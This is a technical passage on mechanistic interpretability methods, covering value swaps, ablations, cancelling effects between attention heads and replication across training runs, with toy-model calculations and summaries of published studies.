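Value swaps can also miss heads that matter because of where they attend, rather than because of any difference in the values they read. In Gandikota and colleagues' model, an earlier group of 16 such heads matched the shape in the question to a panel in the image. Giving these heads the donor's image values left the answer unchanged in 95.4% of cases, but patching queries and keys in a largely overlapping group made the model use the donor's panel in 95.0%.

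A successful swap also does not show that the route is the only one. To look for others, the researcher can edit the token, then restore the original value in the route being tested. If the answer returns to the original, the other routes were not enough to carry the change. In the small model, editing cell 3 from B to A moves logit(A) − logit(B) from −6 to +6. Restoring H0's original value brings it back only to 0, because the edit still reaches the output through H1.

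Gandikota and colleagues ran this kind of test on 16 heads that carried the chosen location from the question to the point where the model answered. When these heads read values from a run with a different chosen location, the model used that location in 89.0% of cases. When the researchers changed the location earlier in the model but let these heads read their original values, the model gave its original answer in 99.8% of cases. So on this task, no other route carried enough information about the new location to change the answer.

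## When do real effects cancel out?

An intervention can have no visible effect because two real effects have opposite signs and similar sizes. Sometimes the choice of vectors to replace, inputs to average over or score to report forces this cancellation. In other cases, the model has learned components that oppose each other even without an intervention. Redundancy is different, because several heads push the answer in the same direction.

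### Swapping only some of the routes

Swapping only H0's value produces a tie in the small model, because H1 still reads the real token. A researcher who recorded only the answer might conclude that H0 does not carry the cell's content, even though its contribution has completely reversed.

Suppose the input is A B A A with a pointer to cell 3, so each head adds +3 to logit(A) − logit(B), and the donor token is B. The total after the swap depends on what H1 is doing:

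| State of H1 | Total when H0 reads A | Total when H0 reads the donor's B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | +6 | 0 | −6 |
| Mean-ablated | +3 | −3 | −6 |
| Also given the donor's B | 0 | −6 | −6 |

The swap lowers the total by 6 in every row, and only the starting total differs. Either mean-ablating H1 first or swapping both heads together lets the output follow the donor.

The problem gets worse with more heads. If *n* heads each add 3 and the researcher swaps the values in *k* of them, the total becomes 3(*n* − 2*k*), so the output follows the donor only if *k* is more than half of *n*. In a model with five such heads, swapping the values in any one head would leave a total of +9. The follow rate for single-head swaps would be 0%, even though all five heads carry the content.

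Swapping every route shows that the routes together carry the content, but not how much each one carries. Ablating H1 first works only if H1's average output favours neither answer. If every reference input had the answer A, that average would be +3 and the swap would again give 0. The researcher also needs a run with H1 ablated and no swap, because its effect is the difference between the ablated runs with and without the swap.

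### Averages that must be zero

A signed average can hide an effect even when every single input shows it. Mean ablation removes what Park and colleagues treat as the head's deviation $\delta(x)$ from its mean $\mu$. Over the reference inputs, these deviations sum to zero by definition. If the logit difference depends on the head's output only through a fixed vector *u*, its average change over those *n* inputs is

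$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_x \delta(x)\cdot u = 0$$

In the balanced small model, mean-ablating H0 changes logit(A) − logit(B) from +6 to +3 on 32 inputs and from −6 to −3 on the other 32. The average change is zero, the same as for a useless head, even though the margin shrinks by 3 on every input.

Zero ablation does not solve the problem, because it changes the average by $-\mu \cdot u$, which depends only on the constant part of the head's output. For the version of H0 that adds a constant +2, the change is −2 whether or not the head also reads the cell.

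The remedy is to align the sign with the correct answer. Let *y* be +1 when the answer is A and −1 when it is B, so the margin is *y* times the logit difference. If $c(x) = h(x)\cdot u$ is the head's contribution, mean ablation lowers the average margin by

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_x y(x)\,\delta(x)\cdot u = \mathrm{Cov}(y, c)$$

This is the covariance between the correct answer and what the head adds. For H0, it equals 3 on balanced inputs. When 80% of the answers are A, it equals 1.92, which matches the fall from 6.00 to 4.08 calculated earlier.

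Even after the signs are aligned, effects can cancel out if a head helps on some inputs and hurts on others. For example, mean-ablating the version of H0 that always reads cell 3 lowers the margin by 3 on 40 of the 64 inputs and raises it by 3 on the other 24. The average fall is only 0.75, but the average absolute change is 3. Reporting how many margins rose and how many fell reveals the cancellation.

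*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes a fast way to estimate the effects of activation patching in large models. The method takes the absolute value of the estimate for each pair of prompts before averaging, so that positive and negative effects don't cancel. However, the score then no longer shows whether a component helps or hurts, and noise no longer averages out. If a useless head's measured effects were normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1, its average absolute effect would still be about 0.8. Matched control heads can show how large a score noise alone produces.

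### Exchanging two values in the same prompt

A researcher can also test a head without a donor, by exchanging the value vectors at two positions of one prompt. Let $a_i$ and $a_j$ be the attention weights on the two positions. Before multiplication by the output matrix, the head's output changes by

$$(a_i v_j + a_j v_i) - (a_i v_i + a_j v_j) = (a_i - a_j)(v_j - v_i)$$

The change is zero whenever the two weights are equal, however different the values are.

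In A B B A with a pointer to cell 3, H0 gives cells 3 and 4 weights of 1 and 0, so exchanging their values changes its contribution by (1 − 0)(3 − (−3)) = +6. If H0 instead spread its attention evenly over the four cells, the change would be 0, although H0's output would still depend on both cells. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the exchange would change the contribution by +1.2. Replacing the two values separately, as in an ordinary value swap, would change it by +3.6 for cell 3 and −2.4 for cell 4.

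An exchange therefore tests whether the head weights two positions differently, not whether it reads them. Replacing one value at a time shows the two effects separately. In layer 0, an exchange moves the position embeddings along with the tokens, unlike an ordinary value swap.

Shuffling the values at all positions has a similar limitation. Averaged over every possible shuffle, each position supplies the mean value, so the head's output is the same as with uniform attention. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026) used a shuffle to study attention heads in Pythia models, specifically heads that push against the correct answer. In the 410-million-parameter model, shuffling the values read by one such head removed 82% of its direct push against the correct label on one task and 52% on another. This is good evidence that the push depends on which value receives which weight.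 The rest could still depend on the prompt's content, because the shuffled head passes on a mixture of the same values.

### Shifts that softmax removes

Softmax turns logits into probabilities, and adding the same constant *k* to every logit $z_t$ leaves all of them unchanged:

$$\frac{e^{z_t + k}}{\sum_s e^{z_s + k}} = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}$$

If a head adds 5 to every logit, removing it lowers the correct answer's logit by 5 but doesn't change the output probabilities. A researcher who tracked only that logit would report a large effect. Measuring each logit relative to the average over the whole vocabulary avoids this mistake.

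A shift shared by only the two candidate answers leaves the margin between them unchanged but can alter the output if other tokens compete. For example, if A, B and a third token C have logits of 2, 0 and 2, adding 2 to both A and B leaves their margin at 2 but raises A's probability from 47% to 79%. Reporting A's probability as well as the margin would reveal this effect.

### Heads that erase another head's output

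The cancellations above come from the experiment. Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2021 that a model might also learn to cancel some of its own outputs. Many components share the residual stream's limited dimensions, so some might free up space by removing what earlier ones wrote.

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in GELU-4L, a language model with four layers. To measure how much of a head's output *b* was present in another vector *a*, they used the projection ratio:

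$$\frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}$$

A ratio of 1 means the output is fully present, and a later component with a ratio of −1 would remove all of it.

On 300 samples of training text, the output of head L0H2 (head 2 in layer 0) stayed almost fully present until layer 2, where six of the eight heads wrote in the opposite direction. Together, they typically erased about 90% of what L0H2 had written, with a median summed ratio of −0.907 (−0.903 in an earlier version of the study). The middle half of the ratios ran from −1.128 to −0.700, so in some cases the six heads removed more than L0H2 had added.

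The researchers then subtracted L0H2's output from the vectors that the layer-2 heads used to compute their values, and left it in the stream everywhere else. The ratio after layer 2 was 0.91 instead of 0.12, so the erasure depended mostly on the layer-2 heads reading L0H2's output.

This matters for direct logit attribution, which multiplies a head's output by the model's final output matrix as if nothing later changed it. On average, the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of L0H2's apparent contribution to the logits. In one prompt, about something in a cupboard "either on the top or on the", L0H2 appeared to support "bottom" over "top". The apparent support was just as strong when the researchers fed L0H2 unrelated text, so it was a static prior.

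Janiak and colleagues recommend testing prompts with different correct answers, because a constant push towards one token cancels out in a balanced average. This cancellation is useful because it removes an artefact. They also recommend activation patching, which includes a head's effects through later components. The study covers one head in one model and does not show how common erasure is.

Fast approximations also become less reliable when a component's direct and indirect effects oppose each other. Suppose a component changes a score by +10 directly and by −9 through later components, for a total of +1. If an estimate overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is +0.1, a tenth of the true value. Kramár and colleagues reduce this risk by repeating their estimate with one layer's contribution blocked at a time, then averaging the absolute values of the results. In two of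 the worst cases that this method corrected, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect. A third case had no direct effect, so opposition between direct and indirect effects cannot explain it, though two indirect routes might have cancelled.

In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) measured opposition on a finer scale, counting each MLP unit and each channel of an attention head as a component. Across 18 models, the contributions against the predicted token added up to a median of seven times the net contribution, so the supporting ones added up to about eight times the net. These totals depend on how finely a researcher divides the model. A head that adds +1 might consist of channels that add +8 and −7, but it would show no opposition if counted as one component.

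Oskin interprets most of the opposing contributions as maintaining the residual stream rather than forming a rival circuit. The strongest evidence for a small circuit comes from a model trained for the study. Keeping eight selected components at a position and setting the others there to zero was enough to produce the same token, while keeping eight random components never did so in 115 predictions. This does not establish what the other components were doing.

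### Why removing one opposed head can look larger than removing both

Suppose H0 adds 6 to the small model's margin and H1 subtracts 4, so the intact margin is 2. H1 might lower the margin independently of H0, or it might read H0's output and cancel two-thirds of it.

| Version of H1 | Intact | Without H0 | Without H1 | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposes independently | 2 | −4 | 6 | 0 |
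| Cancels H0's output | 2 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

If H1 lowers the margin independently of H0, removing H0 lowers the margin by 6 and removing H1 raises it by 4. Removing both lowers it by only 2, because the two changes partly offset each other. A researcher who tested only the pair would underestimate the effect of each head.

If H1 cancels H0's output, removing H0 also leaves H1 with nothing to cancel, so the margin falls by only 2. The interaction is 2 − 2 − (−4) = +4. The two heads cannot substitute for each other here, although a positive interaction can suggest otherwise. The margin rises when H1 is removed, which shows that the heads oppose each other. Ablating H1 first also shows H0's full contribution, because removing H0 then lowers the margin from 6 to 0 in both versions.

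*Copy Suppression* describes a head of the second kind in GPT-2 small. After "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" again. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". *Copy Suppression* points out that methods that search only for components that favour the correct answer can miss such heads. These heads may look harmful on a narrow task and still improve the model's predictions on ordinary text.

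Wang found opposition that was closer to the first kind. Each prompt gave four pairs of numbers labelled A or B according to a hidden rule, and the model had to label a fifth pair. Threshold rules mostly compared a number or a sum with a cutoff, while remainder rules depended on whether a sum was divisible by a given number. Heads called writers supported the correct label, and heads called cancellers opposed it. Wang assigned these roles on one set of prompts, then set the heads' outputs to zero on 500 others. The table shows how far the average margin moved, in nats.

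| Rules and model | Without writers | Without cancellers | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold, 410M | −0.25 | +0.29 | 0.00 |
| Threshold, 1B | −0.56 | +0.16 | −0.43 |
| Threshold, 1.4B | −0.32 | +0.15 | −0.13 |
| Remainder, 410M | −0.39 | +0.16 | −0.14 |
| Remainder, 1B | −0.99 | +0.21 | −0.78 |
| Remainder, 1.4B | −0.49 | +0.13 | −0.38 |

In the first row, removing both groups had almost no effect on the average margin, although removing either group alone changed it. In every row, the joint effect was within 0.09 nats of the sum of the separate effects, so the groups' contributions were approximately additive.

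Removing the cancellers also raised accuracy in all six cases, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. But the models did poorly on these tasks. The 410M model got only 54.6% of the threshold questions right, where guessing would get about half. The cancellers may be useful on other tasks, since one group opposed the right label on a rule task but supported correct answers when the model had to supply antonyms.

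On the remainder task, removing both groups from the 410M model lowered the average margin by 0.14 nats but raised accuracy by 8.4 points. This can happen when small improvements correct many answers while larger losses on other prompts lower the average. A study of opposed heads should therefore report how the effects are distributed as well as the average margin.

### Copying before suppression

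Opposed mechanisms can develop at different times. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) studied the name task in Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. The correct answer is the name that appears once, but early in training the models ranked the repeated name higher. At its lowest point, the 160M model ranked the correct name higher on only 31.7% of prompts, with an average margin of −0.753. By the end of training, its average margin was +3.790.

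To find the cause, the researchers selected heads whose replacement improved the early model's preference, then tested them on new prompts by replacing their outputs at the last position with averages from prompts in which no name was repeated. This raised the margin by 0.804 in the 160M model, 0.285 in the 410M model and 0.381 in the 1B model. In a further test of the 160M model, replacing the selected heads raised the margin by 1.092, while replacing each of 200 matched sets of heads changed it by −0.023 to +0.056. The contrast was much weaker in a separately trained 160M model, where replacing the selected heads raised the margin by 0.319 and replacing the most effective matched set raised it by 0.316.

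A value swap then tested whether these heads copied the name. It replaced the values at the repeated name's first mention but not at its second. In the released 160M model, even this partial swap lowered the original name's logit by 2.03 and raised the substituted name's by 2.26, which shows clearly that the heads followed the substituted name. A follow rate based on the model's top answer could have missed this effect, because the top answer was neither name on 98.67% of prompts before any intervention.

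Another of their tests comes close to a forced cancellation. To see whether the heads' choice between the two mentions protected the model from copying, Dahiya and Blondin divided the heads' attention equally between the mentions. By the same algebra as for an exchange, this changes a head's output by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(a_i - a_j)(v_j - v_i)$$

All seven average differences were smaller than 0.02. Both positions held the same name, so their value vectors may have been similar. If they were, the difference would be small however the heads divided their attention. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether the models had learned a protective attention pattern.

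The head that later suppresses the repeated name was almost inactive at this stage. In the 160M model, it gave less than 1% of its attention to the name's second mention, compared with 93% at the end of training. Multiplying its early output by 16 raised the margin only from −0.753 to −0.535, but replacing its early weights with its final ones raised it to +0.849. The early model therefore largely lacked suppression, rather than having suppression that copying outweighed.

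In the final 160M model, replacing the suppressing head's output with its average lowered the margin by 2.66. But replacing the early copying heads no longer consistently helped, and in this model they eventually supported the correct name. The study shows that copying did harm before suppression developed, but not that the finished model still copies at full strength and cancels the result. Its main comparison measures the copying and suppressing heads separately. Replacing both groups together in the finished model, as well as each alone, would show how far they still oppose each other.

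## How should the tests be combined, and how strong a claim can they support together?

Each test leaves questions that another can answer, and the order matters because later results can only be interpreted alongside earlier ones. A fall in the margin means little without a floor to compare it with. If a value swap leaves the answer unchanged, the researcher needs to know whether other heads carry the same information before concluding much from it.

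### An order of work for one small model

Before starting, the researcher chooses the inputs and the score, and sets some inputs aside for the final tests. The work then has seven steps:

1. Score the intact model and the best constant guess. If the two are close, there is little behaviour to explain. The small model has a margin of 6 and gets every answer right, while a constant guess gets 50%.
2. Mean-ablate every head at once. This supplies the floor and exposes code that leaks information or misses a layer. In the small model the margin falls to 0 and accuracy to 50%, so the whole margin depends on attention.
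3. Mean-ablate each head alone, and compare the result with several draws of matched controls. A single draw can mislead: in one part of Pythia 1B, Xu found that the control's effect depended mainly on which heads the draw happened to include. In the small model, removing either head costs 3 points of margin and no accuracy.
4. Ablate heads in groups, because single knockouts miss heads that can stand in for each other. Removing both H0 and H1 brings the small model down to its floor.
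5. Swap layer-0 values one position at a time, with the swap controls. The knockouts have shown that the heads matter, but not what they carry. On A B B A with a pointer to cell 3, giving H0 the value for A at cell 3 moves logit(A) − logit(B) from −6 to 0.
6. Repeat the swap with the other heads ablated, so that they can't hide its effect. Without H1, the same swap moves the difference from −3 to +3 and the answer follows the donor.
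7. Repeat the work on models trained from other random starting points, since everything so far concerns one set of weights.

Steps 1 to 6 support the claim that H0 carries the content of cell 3 to the pointer's position, and that this content can determine the answer when H1 is absent. Supporting the same claim about H1 requires a value swap in layer 1. To show that the heads look up whichever cell the pointer indicates, the researcher also has to repeat the swaps with other pointers.

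Step 1 takes some care because the right guessing rate depends on what information the model has. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained a one-layer model with a single head on a symbolic version of the name task. The model gave each of the two names in the prompt a probability of about 50%, which is chance between those two names but above the guessing rate for a model without attention. There were six equally common names and the readout token never changed, so a model without attention could not have been right more than one time in six. The single head had therefore narrowed six names to two. A model with a second head got every answer right.

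### What each pattern of results leaves open

| Results | Explanations still standing | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| The score stays high with all attention ablated | The readout token or a common answer gives the answer away, or the code missed a layer | Balance the answers for each readout token, then change an earlier token and check that the logits stay the same |
| Ablating all attention destroys the behaviour, but no single knockout changes accuracy | Parallel routes, a backup, many small contributions, or a saturated score | Measure the margin, then ablate groups |
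| A knockout lowers the margin, but matched controls lower it as much | General damage, or controls that also belong to the circuit | Test other tasks and draw more controls |
| Either of two knockouts removes the whole margin, and so do both together | One head feeds the other, or the output needs both directly | Ablate the earlier head while holding the later one at its intact output |
| A knockout lowers the margin, but a value swap has no effect | The head reads another position, guides another head's attention, or carries something that the donor doesn't change | Swap at other positions, then patch the head's whole output from donors that differ in one respect |
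| A swap weakens the answer, but the output doesn't follow the donor | Disruption, or another route that still carries the original content | Use a same-answer donor, then swap again with the other routes ablated |
| A swap makes the answer follow the donor, but knocking out the same head leaves accuracy unchanged | A backup, or a weaker parallel route | Ablate the head while holding the others at their intact outputs |
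| The average effect is near zero, but single inputs show large effects | Opposite effects on different inputs | Count rises and falls, and align the sign with the correct answer |
| The result appears in some training runs only | The runs learned different solutions, or the same role sits in a different head | Find the corresponding heads in each run and repeat the group tests |

Combining tests can separate explanations that one kind of test cannot. Knockouts give the same results in the small model's parallel-routes and backup versions, but a value swap in H0 gives different results. In the backup version, H1 stays inactive as long as H0 has written any letter, so the answer becomes the donor's letter. In the parallel-routes version, H1 still contributes the original letter, so the swap produces a tie between the two letters.

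### A circuit that predicted the effect of an edit

In *Circuit explained*, Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026) isolated a circuit by ablation and then used it to predict what an edit would do. Their transformer had an encoder, which processed the prompt, and a decoder, which produced the answer while attending to the encoder's output. Each part had two layers of eight heads.

The prompt defined some symbols as colours and some as functions. For example, it might define A as red, B as blue and D as pink, and give "B S D" as pink, blue, pink. The function S therefore outputs its second argument, then its first, then its second again, so the answer to "A S B" is blue, red, blue. The model got 94% of 2,000 new combinations right.

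Tang and colleagues traced the circuit backwards from the output head, the decoder head that contributed most to the correct colour. They mean-ablated the direct paths into it to find which earlier heads it depended on. They first tested sufficiency by leave-one-in ablation and, where no head stood out, tested necessity by ablating one source head at a time. In both tests, they measured how often the output head attended most to the colour that the model would write next. Sufficiency here therefore means that a head can guide the output head's attention, which is a weaker claim than that it can produce the answer.

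In the proposed mechanism, encoder heads label each colour with the position of its symbol in the question. In "A S B", for example, red (A) is labelled first and blue (B) third. The decoder uses the function's definition to determine which position comes next, and the output head attends to the colour with that label. If this is right, swapping the two position labels should make the output head attend to the wrong colour.

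To test the prediction, the researchers used a first-layer value swap. They exchanged the two symbols' position embeddings in the values read by a first-layer encoder head, which changes only where each symbol appears to be, and froze the route that supplies the output head's query. The output head's attention moved to the predicted colour. Randomly shuffling the position embeddings did not produce this shift.

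The effect on the answers was weaker. Accuracy fell from 94% to 76%, although the logits moved in the predicted direction. If accuracy was scored against the original answers, the follow rate was at most 24%. Tang and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, which is plausible because two other decoder heads also write the answer and no single knockout did much harm. The obvious next experiment, step 6, would be to repeat the exchange with those two heads ablated and count how often the model writes the predicted colour. As it stands, the study gives strong evidence about what directs the output head's attention, but weaker evidence that this circuit controls what the model writes.

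The researchers found similar heads in a second model with three layers in each part and four heads per layer, although one head there combined two roles. But the mechanism is narrow, since accuracy fell to chance when they moved the function symbol from the middle of the question to the front.

### Tests whose results are partly guaranteed

A test whose outcome follows from the model's structure can look like independent confirmation. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) studied models with two layers and one head per layer, like the small model. The models learned to close nested brackets of 20 to 40 types in the right order. When the next token was a closing bracket, the layer-1 head gave almost all its weight to the matching opening bracket.

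Blocking the head's connection to the opening bracket lowered accuracy on widely separated pairs by 96.7 percentage points, while blocking a random connection lowered it by 1.4. But most random connections had almost no weight to begin with, so blocking them would probably change little. Blocking the connection to the opening bracket also shifts the head's weight to other positions, so the head may pass on information from the wrong brackets as well as losing information from the right one. Replacing the value at the opening bracket with an average, while keeping the attention weights fixed, would separate these two effects.

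Sharma and colleagues then patched activations from an intact run into a corrupted one at the position that makes the prediction. Patching before layer-1 attention repaired essentially none of the damage, and patching after it repaired all of it. The second result was guaranteed, because no attention remains after layer 1 and the rest of the computation at that position depends only on the patched vector. The first result is informative because it shows that the necessary information had not yet reached that position before layer-1 attention.

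Probes could also recover how deeply the brackets were nested, but removing the directions the probes found barely affected the model's accuracy. The probes' success was therefore little evidence that the model used nesting depth in that form.

### Six heads in a particle-physics classifier

In *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rai and Ganguly (2026) looked for a circuit in a transformer that classifies jets as started by top quarks or as background. Jets are the sprays of particles produced in high-energy collisions. The model had 16 heads in four layers, followed by two attention layers that combined the particles into one summary.

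The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random top-quark jet above a random background jet. Guessing gives 0.5, and the intact model scored 0.979. When they kept only the six heads whose zero ablation did the most damage and removed the other ten, the AUC was 0.953, or 97.3% of the original.

That percentage is hard to interpret without a baseline. A simple classifier trained on the average of the particles' embeddings, before any of the 16 heads had acted, reached 0.918, so much of the information doesn't depend on those heads. The two summary layers were also still working in the circuit test. Ablating all 16 heads would show how much of the 0.953 the six heads supply.

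Rai and Ganguly also compared their circuit with 200 random sets of six heads. The random sets averaged 0.869, but eight of them did at least as well as the circuit, which gives a p-value of 9/201, or about 0.045. At a rate of eight in 200, about 320 of the 8,008 possible sets would do at least as well. The random sets did not have the circuit's distribution over layers (two heads in layer 0, three in layer 1 and one in layer 3). Only 96 sets have that distribution, so testing them all would be quick.

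The researchers say they did not run a true minimality test. They added the six heads one at a time and found that the first alone kept 88.6% of the original AUC, while the fifth raised the AUC from 0.909 to 0.947. The fifth head's contribution may depend on the heads already present. To check for unnecessary heads, they could remove each one in turn from the full set of six.

Their path patching restored one head's original output in a run on corrupted jets. The score for each head was

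$$\frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{corrupted}}}{d_{\text{original}} - d_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

where *d* is the average logit for "top quark" minus the average logit for "background". The original average was 0.021 and the corrupted one 0.089, so the denominator was only −0.068. The leading head scored +4.25, which corresponds to a shift of −0.29, well past the original value. Rai and Ganguly describe this head as sufficient to recover most of the signal, but the calculation doesn't justify that. Elsewhere in the study, top-quark jets averaged about +3.7 and background jets about −2.5, so an average near zero probably reflects cancellation between the two classes. The scores kept their signs under a second kind of corruption, which is reassuring about their stability but doesn't remove this problem. Aligning the sign with each jet's correct class would.

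### Repeating the work on other training runs

Rai and Ganguly trained five models from different random seeds, the numbers that determine a run's random choices. They averaged only the zero-ablation scores over all five models, and ran the path patching on one of them.

They report that the same six heads were the most important in every run, though their order varied. This agreement is surprising because the numbering of heads within a layer is normally arbitrary, and swapping all the weights of two heads leaves the model's function unchanged. If the leading head in layer 0 were equally likely to be any of the four, five independent runs would agree on its number only once in 256 times. The runs may have had something in common, such as their starting weights, which would be worth checking before counting the agreement as replication.

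Researchers therefore need to match heads by what they do before comparing runs. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 50 copies of each of their smaller architectures and five of each GPT-2-sized one. They matched each head in one copy to the head with the most similar attention patterns in the same layer of every other copy. In one eight-layer model, the average similarity was 1.0 in layer 1 but about 0.70 in layer 5. Heads in the middle layers were generally the hardest to match.

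Heads with similar attention patterns may have different effects, so researchers still have to repeat the knockouts and swaps on the matched heads. A matching head may also be in a different layer. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) describes heads that attend to the preceding token in retrained Pythia models. These heads tended to appear after about 1,000 training steps whatever the seed, but in Pythia-14M they formed in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. A claim about a kind of head can therefore hold across retrained models even if the layer and head number change.

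Sometimes an effect found in one model does not repeat in another trained on the same task. Sharma and colleagues trained four models to make a verb agree with its subject. Blocking layer-1 attention from the verb to the subject reduced accuracy to chance in three of them. All four scored above 99% when intact, so those scores alone could not show that one model differed.

A few successful repeats also leave a lot of room for exceptions. If all *n* independent runs show an effect, the 95% upper limit on the share of runs without it is

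$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

This is 45% for five runs and 6% for 50. One of the main advantages of small transformers for this work is that they take little enough compute to train many times.

Changing the architecture is a harder test. Adhikari's one-layer model solved the name task by adding the outputs of two heads. A model with one head in each of two layers also solved it, but its second head relied on the first. Removing the first head's output from the input to the second head's queries lowered accuracy by about 100%. Removing it only from the input to the values lowered accuracy by about 93%, and only from the input to the keys by about 27%. Xu found that the same search procedure worked on three larger language models with different training pipelines, but did not find the same circuit in each. A circuit found in one model is therefore best treated as a hypothesis about other models.

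### When a necessary head fails to transfer its computation

The strongest challenge to combining these tests comes from a study of three instruction-tuned language models (versions of Qwen, Llama and Mistral) with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers looked for heads that determine which operation the model performs, such as picking the largest number or the smallest. Some heads seemed to pass three tests. Zeroing them harmed performance on one kind of question more than on others, a simple classifier could recover information about the operation from their outputs, and restoring their outputs repaired the damage.

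The researchers then tried to transfer the operation by inserting a head's activations from a donor prompt into a prompt for a different operation. If the head carried the choice of operation, the donor's answer should become more likely.

| Head | Damage repaired by restoring the head in the prompt | Change in log-probability of the donor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, properties of numbers (layer 0, head 5) | 100% | +0.001 |
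| Mistral, order of dates (layer 25, head 12) | 102% | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparing numbers (layer 8, head 11) | 95% | −0.21 |
| Qwen, adding and subtracting times (layer 0, head 0) | 82% | +1.209 |

The control undermines the apparent success of the last result. Donor prompts that asked for the same operation as the recipient raised the corresponding log-probability even more, by 1.338, so the patch was evidently carrying over something general about the donor prompt.

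The three models and five kinds of question make 15 combinations. Roughly eight of these received the full transfer test with matched controls, and none of those eight showed a clean transfer. The result is consistent, but nearly half the combinations did not receive the full test.

The three earlier tests are also less independent than they appear. Restoring a head's original output at every position undoes the ablation, so complete repair is guaranteed. Restoring it at only some positions shows where the head's output matters. For one arithmetic head in Qwen, restoring the output in the prompt repaired only 2% of the damage, while restoring it in the answer repaired all of it. That head probably helps produce the answer after another part of the model has chosen the operation.

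The failed transfers count against the other heads only to the extent that the test could have detected a success. The researchers recovered known task representations when they inserted them into prompts that didn't specify the task. In a small two-layer model trained for the study, they found a state that could override the prompt's operation in only one of three seeds. Neither check used the kind of information that a head in the larger models would have to carry.

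The paper is inconsistent about the test's sensitivity. Its main text treats a weak effect in another Qwen head as evidence that the test is sensitive enough, but an appendix says the effect does not show this, and the abstract also warns that the positive controls leave caveats. The cautious reading is better supported, because the effect changed no answers in the hardest cases and controls with the same answer could produce shifts of similar size.

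A failed transfer refutes the claim that a head's activation is enough to impose its operation on another prompt, but not the claim that the head takes part in the operation. In the small model, inserting H0's output from an A input into a B input gives only a tie, because H1 still reads B. If the recipient's named cell were blank and contributed nothing through H1, the same output would make the model answer A. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* also raises the possibility that several heads share one function, which becomes visible only after the model adds their outputs together. Patching one of them would then transfer only part of the information.

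The researcher also has to predict the right result. Suppose H0 writes only the address of the named cell and H1 reads that cell's contents. The donor is A B B A with a pointer to cell 4, and the recipient is A B A B with a pointer to cell 3, so both correct answers are A. Inserting the donor's H0 output into the recipient makes H1 read cell 4 of the recipient, and the model answers B. A researcher who expected the donor's answer, A, would record a failure even though the address transferred. The study avoided this problem in its comparison questions by giving both prompts the same candidate numbers.

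Saying that a role depends on context can excuse any failed test, so the researcher should name the context and predict when transfer will work. If other heads keep the recipient on its original operation, ablating or patching those heads during the transfer should make the recipient switch to the donor's operation. A donor with the same operation as the recipient should cause no such switch. If transfer still fails, and the same method succeeds on a comparable head whose role is known, the researcher should drop the claim that the tested head carries the operation and keep only the knockout result.
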